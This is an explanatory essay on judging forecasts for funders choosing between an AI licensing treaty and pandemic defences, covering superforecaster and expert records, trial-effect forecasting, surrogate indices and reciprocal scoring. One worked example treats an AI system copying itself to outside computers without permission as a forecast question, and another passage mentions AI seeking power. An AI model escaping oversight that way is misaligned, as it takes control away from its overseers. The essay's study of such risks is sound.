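The choice between the two forecasts matters much more to a funder than to the scorekeeper. If L would prevent a tenth of the AI extinction risk, it would lower that risk by 0.3 percentage points under the experts' estimate and by 0.038 under the superforecasters'. That eightfold difference could easily decide whether L is a better use of money than D.

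### Forecasts from decades ago

Another way to learn about distant forecasts is to find old ones that have come due. Muehlhauser tried this and found that most were useless for this purpose. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1980, for instance, 400 cities were predicted to have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had many of the same problems.

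Tetlock and colleagues had a better set of forecasts. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups judged whether each country on a list would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change and whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. By 2022 the researchers could score the 25-year forecasts from both groups. They compared specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, who were also well educated, and with two formulas. One formula always predicted no change. The other gave every country the rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

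The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Nuclear weapons: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

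On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters over both 10 and 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the countries that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they weren't simply more alarmist. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

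This shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the nuclear result rests on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. They had to choose probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors and extended them to longer horizons. They projected that after about fifty years, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a hundred. Beating 50% is a low standard for rare events, since always predicting no change also did so on every question set in the table.

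The forecasts of nuclear war are closest to the problem with L and D. In 1997, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave lower probabilities than the others over 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%), and scored better because no war happened. But the two groups' average forecasts were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate couldn't help anyone choose between them on the longer periods. A single nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the specialists' lead, giving them an average score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

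Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether people's short-range and long-range answers fitted together. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one such event in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 1% chance each year becomes 63% over a century, and a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures and were also the most accurate. A foundation could apply the same test to its graders. A grader who, in 2027, gives the 2060 catastrophe a 10% chance should give it about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, unless they think the danger will change. If they say 0.01%, they should be able to explain when and why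 the danger will grow, and the answer might be something people can watch for.

### Experts predicting their own subject

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether social scientists can predict societal change. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the next twelve months. A second round that November had 120 teams.

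On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical formulas or the forecasts of 802 members of the public who had seen the same data. They beat the public on 4 of 12 measures. They clearly beat all three formulas on one measure in the first round and five in the second. Only one of the first round's winning teams was also among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck can contribute a lot to a good result in one tournament.

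Teams were more accurate when they had published research on the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that teams' confidence in their own expertise didn't help, and that around 80% of the participants had never made forecasts before. The pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict, but the people judging L expect the next few decades to be unusual too.

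### Track records or expertise?

The case for people with good track records is that they have shown skill at giving probabilities, whereas an expert may only have shown that they know a subject. Superforecasters may also be less prone to exaggerate a particular danger. For example, people who think AI is harmless are less likely to spend their careers studying its risks, and those who do study them have a professional interest in the subject seeming important. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving a track record no weight would mean being certain that the future has nothing in common with the past.

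Superforecasters earned their records on political and economic questions that mostly closed within months. Many of those questions had useful base rates, while extinction caused by AI has none. The superforecasters also gave the four AI results in 2025 an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The nuclear specialists' results show that knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts over 25 years.

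Resolving the disagreement depends on what kind of question a catastrophe in 2060 is. Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons, where building a bomb requires a long series of steps that specialists understand and can observe, but not with forecasts about borders, where far less is known about what causes change. L involves both kinds of question. AI researchers probably know more than superforecasters about whether training runs will produce dangerous abilities, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting whether governments would respond in time. For D, virologists can judge how easily someone could make a pathogen more infectious, but not how many people would want to.

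The evidence supports combining the two groups' estimates, because the median helped on the 38 questions with answers, but it doesn't justify giving one group much more weight on the catastrophe itself. Different ways of combining the estimates give different answers. The plain average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.69%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.07%. Taking the median of everyone's estimates would make the answer depend on how many people from each group the organiser had invited. A foundation should compare L and D using each group's estimates separately, because if D wins under both, the foundation doesn't need to decide which group to trust.

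### Nearer questions that bear on distant ones

Since ordinary near-term questions didn't distinguish the two sides, researchers have looked for questions that would. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of questions whose answers would each change the probability of a distant outcome. An expert names an event that could happen by, say, 2030 and would change their estimate of the outcome. The expert then supposes that the event has happened and looks for a later one.

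A good short-term question is one whose answer would, on average, move the long-term estimate a lot. Suppose an expert gives the 2060 catastrophe a 10% chance and considers asking whether an AI system will have copied itself to outside computers without permission by 2030. The expert thinks this has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 18% if it did and lower it to 8% if it didn't. (Weighted by their probabilities, the two must average to the present estimate: 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.) The expected movement is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points.

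The second question is whether AI will pass a certain mathematics exam. The expert is 90% sure it will, and would move their forecast to 10.1% if it did and 9.1% if it didn't. The expected movement is 0.18 points, so the first question is about eighteen times as informative, though the second might attract more attention.

The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled forecasters. By superforecasters' estimates, the average 2030 question from the trees was about nine times as informative about extinction from AI as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast on the four most informative questions from the trees. However, informativeness is measured from the forecasters' own beliefs. If the expert in the example is wrong that the first event would make a catastrophe more likely, watching for it will move their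 estimate in the wrong direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes another project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. The concerned group thought there was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group thought the chance was 0.12%.

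The two groups chose largely different questions. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered surprisingly little to either group, so fast progress on benchmarks may not settle the argument about risk. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point.

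*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public every month. It will run for three years, long enough to show who is accurate about AI itself. In April and May 2026, panel members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

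The panel also repeats its questions, and over nine months both groups came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. This fits the evidence that superforecasters had underestimated AI, though it may also show that they respond better to new information.

Writing questions is still difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described some answers as the chances of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but respondents had predicted what share of the panel would choose each description. A person certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

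Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This matters for L because it would show whether governments are willing to act. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the models were already public.

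The panel has also produced forecasts close to the outcome that L is meant to affect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The fivefold gap may not measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because the risk may also depend on why progress is slow. A world where AI progresses slowly because governments cooperate may be safer than one where researchers ran out of ideas, and nobody asked the experts which of those worlds L would bring about.

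## Can anyone predict what a policy will change?

The median expert's forecasts of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid are state forecasts. To score L, a foundation needs an impact forecast, and someone who is good at state forecasts can be bad at impact forecasts. A doctor may know almost exactly how many patients with a disease die within a year and still be wrong about whether a new drug would save any of them.

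### Checking an impact forecast

Nobody can ever check an impact forecast for L, but researchers can check one for a randomised trial, because they see what happens both with and without the action. Suppose they randomly choose 10,000 of 20,000 patients to get a text reminder about a vaccine, and later find that 32% of them got vaccinated, compared with 30% of the others. Since chance decided who got the reminder, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the 2-point difference is a fair estimate of the reminder's effect, give or take about 1.3 points of sampling error. A forecast of a 5-point increase would have been about 3 points too high.

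Researchers run many such trials, so a forecaster can build up a record on impact forecasts in a reasonable time. Researchers also often register a public plan beforehand that says what they will do, to whom, and what they will measure, and forecasters can use it to predict the results before they are known. To compare trials that measure different things, researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 and tutoring raises them by 3, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

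### Optimism, and how to correct for it

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe their studies and invite people to predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. They received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results.

Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a study was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the study's field made no difference. Expertise did help the nuclear specialists predict which countries would build a bomb, so it may be more useful for predicting what will happen than for predicting how much a programme will change it.

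More confident forecasters were less accurate, contrary to most earlier research. Vivalt (2025) attributes this to particular forecasters who were overconfident in study after study. A paid panel that answered most of the surveys did well, but other repeat forecasters did not reliably do so. People who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others, which let DellaVigna and Vivalt identify a group of "superforecasters". A foundation therefore has reason to give extra weight to graders with good records on trials, but not to graders who sound sure about L.

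Forecasts of a policy's effect can be much too optimistic. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, a 2022 reanalysis of forecasts about text messages and vaccination, reports that behavioural scientists expected the average message to raise vaccination by 4.5 percentage points, while the actual increase in the trial was 2.1 points. Scientists who had run more than five similar trials overestimated by less than those who had run none, but still by about 2.2 points.

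If every forecast were twice too high, L and D would keep their order and only their comparison with other uses of the money would suffer. But some forecasts are less dependable than others, and correcting for that can change the order. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging even a small crowd's forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and shrinking the result towards a realistic benchmark. A standard way to shrink a forecast f is

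adjusted forecast = b + w(f − b), with w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here b is the average effect of similar programmes, s is how much their true effects vary, and e is the typical error of the forecast. The formula gives the best guess if effects and errors both follow bell curves and the errors average zero, so any consistent exaggeration has to be removed from the forecast first.

Suppose a panel expects L to cut the risk of the 2060 catastrophe by 3 percentage points and D to cut it by 2. Let b be zero and s be 1 point. If the typical forecast error, e, is 2 points for L and 1 point for D, then w is 0.2 for L and 0.5 for D. The adjusted forecasts are 0.6 points for L and 1.0 for D, so D now ranks above L. These inputs are invented. No one has measured e for treaties, though researchers can measure it for text messages.

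Ranking two policies may be easier than estimating the effect of either. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials of treatments ranging from psychotherapy to soft-skills training. An individual academic picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. A majority vote of seven such academics would be right about 80% of the time if their errors were independent, but academics who have read the same papers probably make some of the same mistakes.

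### Effects that take years

L's benefits would take decades to appear, and scoring forecasts against a ten-year trial would take nearly as long. Bernard, who drew the distinction between state and impact forecasts, avoided the wait by using seven trials that were already well under way. The only public results came from early in each trial, typically about two years in, and Bernard was going to receive the later results soon. A forecast of a trial's tenth year was therefore in effect an eight-year forecast that could be scored within months.

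In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), 511 people made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than members of the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Combining people's forecasts helped. Randomly chosen participants also received advice on good forecasting, more detail about the programme, or information about the place where it ran, but there was no evidence that any of these improved accuracy.

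The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure of accuracy, a logarithmic score based on the probability each person gave to the range of results around the actual one. Their best guesses were no closer to the actual results than the academics' were. For example, two people might both say the most likely effect is 3 points, but one thinks anything from −1 to 7 is possible and the other allows only 2.5 to 3.5. If the answer is 5, their best guesses are equally wrong, but the second person gets a far worse logarithmic score because they ruled out 5.

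In a follow-up on Manifund, Bernard writes that all three groups were overconfident, and that the experienced forecasters were the least so. Bernard had hoped to recruit 30 of them but fell short because many wanted more than $50 an hour. The sample was big enough to show that they differed from the academics, though I wouldn't put much weight on the size of that difference.

This is discouraging for L. Forecasters in these trials had published early results and were judging programmes with a long record, such as cash grants, but they still struggled to beat simple rules over five to ten years. Knowing how uncertain to be is still useful to a foundation, which could use it to set e in the formula above.

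### Language models as forecasters of trials

Language models have recently become much better at this kind of forecast. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes an earlier test in which predictions by GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a correlation of 0.85 with the average effects in survey experiments, where people read something and answer questions. The correlation was low for field experiments, where researchers change something in people's real lives.

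*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on a broad range of economic programmes. Vivalt gathered the registered plans of studies, nearly all randomised, whose results first appeared in 2026. One model wrote questions from the plans without seeing the results, and a second checked them. This produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but most didn't match any single number that the papers reported. Matching and screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For each question, models predicted the effect and gave a range for it.

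The table shows the average squared error, in squared standard deviations, with each paper counting equally. The comparison rows show the errors from two simple rules.

| Forecast | Papers from January 2026 on (1,459 questions) | Papers from May 2026 on (862 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.032 (GPT-5.5) | 0.021 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.075 | 0.035 |
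| Always predict zero | 0.086 | 0.040 |

The typical miss for GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the average effect in the other papers.

Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials. If a programme's true effect is 0.10 and the trial reports 0.15, a perfect forecast of 0.10 still appears to miss by 0.05. Where the papers give enough information, Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the square of the trial's standard error from each squared miss. GPT-6 Astra's squared error then falls to 0.0145, about 62% lower than the 0.0383 for always predicting zero.

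The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. An 80% range should contain the reported effect 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, the figure was only 65%. Predictions with wider ranges tended to miss by more. The ranges could matter to a funder looking for long shots. Picking the top tenth of effects by the upper end of the range instead of the middle would change 21% to 40% of the choices, though a high upper end may just reflect a small, noisy trial.

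A model that had already read a paper's results would appear to forecast them well. To guard against this, Vivalt used only papers that first became public after each model's stated cutoff date, searched for earlier hints in talks, abstracts, CVs and press reports, and excluded any paper with a leaked result. The models had no web access and had to say whether they remembered a result. They reported remembering none from the 39 papers, but recognised some from papers Vivalt had already excluded, so asking them seems to catch at least some leaks.

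Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, in case leaked answers explained the accuracy. Even with about half the papers removed, the models beat the average-effect rule on the rest. A small risk of leakage remains, because researchers could have revised a registered plan after seeing their first results.

These studies were probably easier to forecast than others, because Vivalt chose ones with detailed plans and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, so the study doesn't show how people would have done on the same questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, L. Alexander (2026) counts conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which already match the best humans on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research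 Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has models estimate how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower, but nobody can check those estimates the way Vivalt checked the models' forecasts.

### From early measurements to a distant effect

Even a perfect forecast of L's first two years would leave out the next thirty. Medical researchers have long faced a smaller version of this problem. They may measure whether an operation shrinks a tumour, look up how tumour size relates to survival, and use both to estimate how much longer patients will live. The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019, does the same with many short-term measurements at once.

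*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) uses the example of a trial that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether more of the children will finish high school at 18, but they have data only up to age 10. The numbers below are invented.

First, the researchers take a different group of children, whom somebody followed from 10 to 18, and work out how the early measurements predict graduation:

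chance of graduating = 20% + 40 points if enrolled at age 10 + 0.5 points per mark on a test

Then they use this formula to predict the chance that each child in the trial will graduate. This prediction is the surrogate index. Finally, they compare the average index in the two halves of the trial. If the cash raised enrolment from 85% to 90% and test scores by 2 marks, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.05 × 40 + 2 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points.

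This only works if the cash affects graduation entirely through enrolment and test scores. If it also made children more confident, and that alone got an extra 1% of them through school, the true effect would be 4 points but the index would estimate only 3. It also requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the early measurements and graduation. Ambitious parents might keep their children enrolled and also push them to graduate, in which case the 40 points is too high. Finally, the formula has to hold for the children in the trial as well as for the group it came from. Using many measurements makes it more likely that they cover every path, and small violations cause only small errors.

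Bernard and colleagues tested the index on nine trials in poorer countries, including deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and cash grants in Uganda, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years later. They hid the long-run outcomes, estimated the effects from earlier measurements, and compared these estimates with the real effects. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method they used. They attribute this to causal paths that nobody had measured and to errors in the prediction formula. Some evidence suggested that the bias was smaller for simple programmes, but it was unclear whether longer gaps between the early measurements and the outcomes made it worse.

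They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. The index's standard errors were also 52% as large as those from the long-run data, because it leaves out the random events that make people's lives differ. Getting the same precision from the long-run outcomes would take about 3.7 times as many people (1/0.52²).

### What would stand in for the 2060 outcome?

For L, the early measurements might be how many governments sign, what share of advanced AI chips is open to inspectors, how many licence applications the authority refuses, and how many secret training runs it finds. The foundation could have all of these by 2032.

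The assumption that L works entirely through them is weak, and the missing paths may be harmful. A company that moves its training to a hidden site adds nothing to the count of licences refused or runs detected, so L could look successful while the danger grew. In the nine trials, the unmeasured paths seem mostly to have helped people, which is why the index worked as a lower bound. With L, an unmeasured path could just as easily make the estimate too high. It could also make the estimate too low, for instance if negotiating the licence gave two rival governments a channel that later helped them through an unrelated crisis.

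The first step is a bigger obstacle, because researchers need a group for whom they know both the early measurements and the final outcome. They had plenty of children who had reached 18, but they have no collection of worlds that adopted various AI treaties and reached 2060, so no data can show how many percentage points of risk an inspected chip removes. The problem is a little smaller for D, because researchers could use past natural outbreaks to estimate how deaths depend on the speed of detection and the supply of protective equipment. But someone designing a pandemic could study the early-warning system and choose a pathogen it detects poorly.

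Without data, a foundation can ask experts to fill in the missing step. Suppose they put the chance of the 2060 catastrophe at 9% if inspectors can see few of the world's advanced chips and 7% if inspectors can see most of them. Suppose they also think L raises the chance that inspectors can see most of them from 10% to 50%. L would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by an estimated 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 percentage points. The foundation could check, at least roughly, the experts' estimate of how much inspection L brings about, but the 2-point difference in risk would remain a judgement.

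### Asking experts about safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected judgements of this sort about real proposals. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The participants then said how the risk would change if AI gained various abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The median expert's answers to one scenario were:

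| Situation | Annual risk of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| As expected | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were protections against users who try to trick AI models into helping with dangerous requests, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the two together cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of what AI had added. Some scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also required companies to keep the models' weights private, so that nobody could remove the protections.

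A foundation could use the same design for D, but it should calculate the difference in risk for each expert and keep all of those impact forecasts, instead of subtracting one median from another. Suppose three experts put the risk without a safeguard at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the risk with it at 1%, 0% and 3%. The median falls from 2% to 1%, although two of the three think the safeguard does nothing. The question's wording matters too, because an expert who imagines a world that has passed a screening law may picture governments that are careful in other ways, and credit the law with some of their caution. The epidemic in the question is about 8,000 times smaller than the catastrophe D is meant to prevent.

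The experts also misjudged what AI could do at the time. The median participant in the survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments until after 2030. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025.

A later trial showed an error in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, brought 153 beginners into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which resembled steps in making a dangerous virus.

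In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would complete all three. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 |
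| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group. They were much better at predicting the success rates with and without AI, but their estimate of AI's impact, the difference between those rates, was nearly as far off as the virologists'. All these medians are rough because the groups were small. The trial's result is rough too, because about five beginners succeeded without AI and four with it. A true gain of up to roughly 6 percentage points would fit the data, but 15 would not. The models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones might help beginners more.

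After 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimates would rise, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They were treating laboratory skill as a surrogate for outbreaks and relying on their own judgment of how the two are connected. Before the trial, a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The people who had forecast the trial best gave a somewhat lower median, 0.18%.

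### From text messages to treaties

People probably expect too much from strategy proposals, as they do from programmes, and the bias may be worse for proposals. Forecasters on the prediction platform had little at stake in whether a text message worked, while L's supporters have spent years on L. The forecasters' accuracy is less likely to carry over to strategy proposals.

One reason is that a trial doesn't change how the rest of the world behaves. Sending reminders to 10,000 patients doesn't lead people to move abroad or other countries to change their policies. L would change the incentives of every AI company and government, and much of its effect, good or bad, would come from their reactions. A forecaster might know exactly how companies in one country respond to licensing but not how companies everywhere would respond if they all faced it at once.

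Forecasters of trials also have a useful starting point, because most effects are small. In Vivalt's sample, the average effect in the other papers predicted a new paper's result fairly well. But similar programmes still vary a lot. In an older collection of studies, Vivalt predicted each paper's result from the others on the same kind of programme and outcome, and was typically off by 0.093 standard deviations. Forecasters of treaties meant to prevent a technology from killing a tenth of humanity have no average effect to start from.

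A trial could test parts of L, however. Organisers could hide mock training runs in 20 of 40 data centres, chosen at random, and send in inspectors who don't know which 20. Half of the inspection teams, also chosen at random, would carry the monitoring equipment that L would fund. Forecasters could predict how much the equipment helps and get a score within a year. D's supporters could put early-warning laboratories in 30 of 60 districts and measure how many days sooner those districts detect the winter's influenza.

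If the equipment raised the share of hidden runs that inspectors find from 60% to 90%, the foundation would know that L could catch 50% more of them in the countries that have joined. It would still have to guess how many of those countries would stay.

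## Can forecasts be scored when no answer will ever arrive?

A trial could show how well L's inspectors find hidden training runs, but not how far the treaty would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A foundation could ask skilled forecasters to estimate that reduction. But people who will never find out whether they were right have little reason to work hard on the question, and little to lose by exaggerating. Intersubjective scoring gives them a reason by comparing each person's judgement with other people's instead of with an outcome. Economists call such payment schemes peer prediction.

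A scheme that pays forecasters for matching one another could lead them to guess what others will say instead of giving their own judgment. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem in a newspaper contest, where readers won by picking the faces that other readers found prettiest. A sensible reader would ignore their own taste and guess what everyone else would guess.

### Reciprocal scoring

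*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for policy questions. To use it on L, an organiser would recruit perhaps 24 people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Members of each group share evidence and argue with one another. Each forecaster then estimates the chance of the 2060 catastrophe twice, first as things stand and then supposing that the world adopts L immediately and nothing else changes.

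The organiser finds each group's median and pays each forecaster less the greater the squared distance between their answer and the *other* group's median. Suppose group B's median estimate is that L cuts the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the prize is $100 minus $10 times that squared distance. A member of group A who said 1 point gets $99.60, and one who said 3 points gets $67.60.

Members of group A can't see group B's answers, but they know that B's members are good forecasters who are trying to be accurate. The best way to guess B's answers may therefore be to work out the right answers themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the result as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

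### The model

Karger and colleagues set this out in a model. Each forecaster puts in some effort, e, and receives a private estimate of the truth, θ. The estimate is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then reports a number f and loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)² + the cost of the effort

where m is the average of everyone's reports. (In their studies, they use the median so that a few wild answers don't matter.) The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is set by the size of the prize. The best report is

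f = (αT + πM) / (α + π)

where T is the forecaster's estimate of the truth and M is what they expect the others to say. (The paper's formula leaves out the division, which a weighted average needs.)

In the model, T and M are equal because everyone's private estimate is unbiased and nobody starts out with any idea of the answer. A forecaster's own estimate is therefore also the best guess of everybody else's, and forecasters give up nothing by reporting honestly. A larger prize also leads them to work harder. If each unit of effort costs c, the best amount of effort is √((α + π)/c), so quadrupling α + π halves the variance of each forecaster's estimate. Averaging many reports reduces the error further, because in the model their errors are independent.

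### Lazy agreement

Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win only if they all give the same answer. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that if the others give it, nobody gains by giving a different one.

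Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the careful work and that Bob and Charlie know someone like her is taking part. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, even if they don't know which participant always does it.

That argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to match. If forecasters are instead paid by how close they come to the other group's median, one conscientious person like Anna isn't enough. If the other eleven people in group B say zero, B's median is zero whatever Anna says, and a member of group A does best by saying zero as well. About half of each group has to be conscientious, which is plausible for volunteers with reputations to protect but less so for a panel that a foundation recruits in a hurry.

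The organiser can help by having outside judges score people's written reasoning and by keeping team membership secret, so that friends in opposite groups can't arrange their answers. Using an obscure fact is also less risky when teams are large and share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same foreign-language article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But this doesn't help someone with a fact nobody else could find, such as an official who knows that a government plans to leave L.

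### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy by using it on questions that would soon resolve. In June 2021 they asked online participants ten questions about the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. For each question, participants estimated five percentiles of the possible results, from the 5th to the 95th. After exclusions for failed attention checks, rushed surveys and impossible answers, 1,284 people remained.

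Chance decided how the researchers would reward them. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy by the Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions. In the table, errors are in standard deviations, zero is the control group's average and lower is better. (Even the control group's median is below zero, because a few people with huge errors raised the average.)

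| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the middle estimate, the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. Across all five numbers, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, and the difference was statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that reciprocal scoring beats no incentive than that it equals Brier scoring, because on plain averages of the main measure, the reciprocal group was 0.06 worse than the Brier group, give or take about 0.13, while Brier scoring's advantage over the lottery was 0.18.

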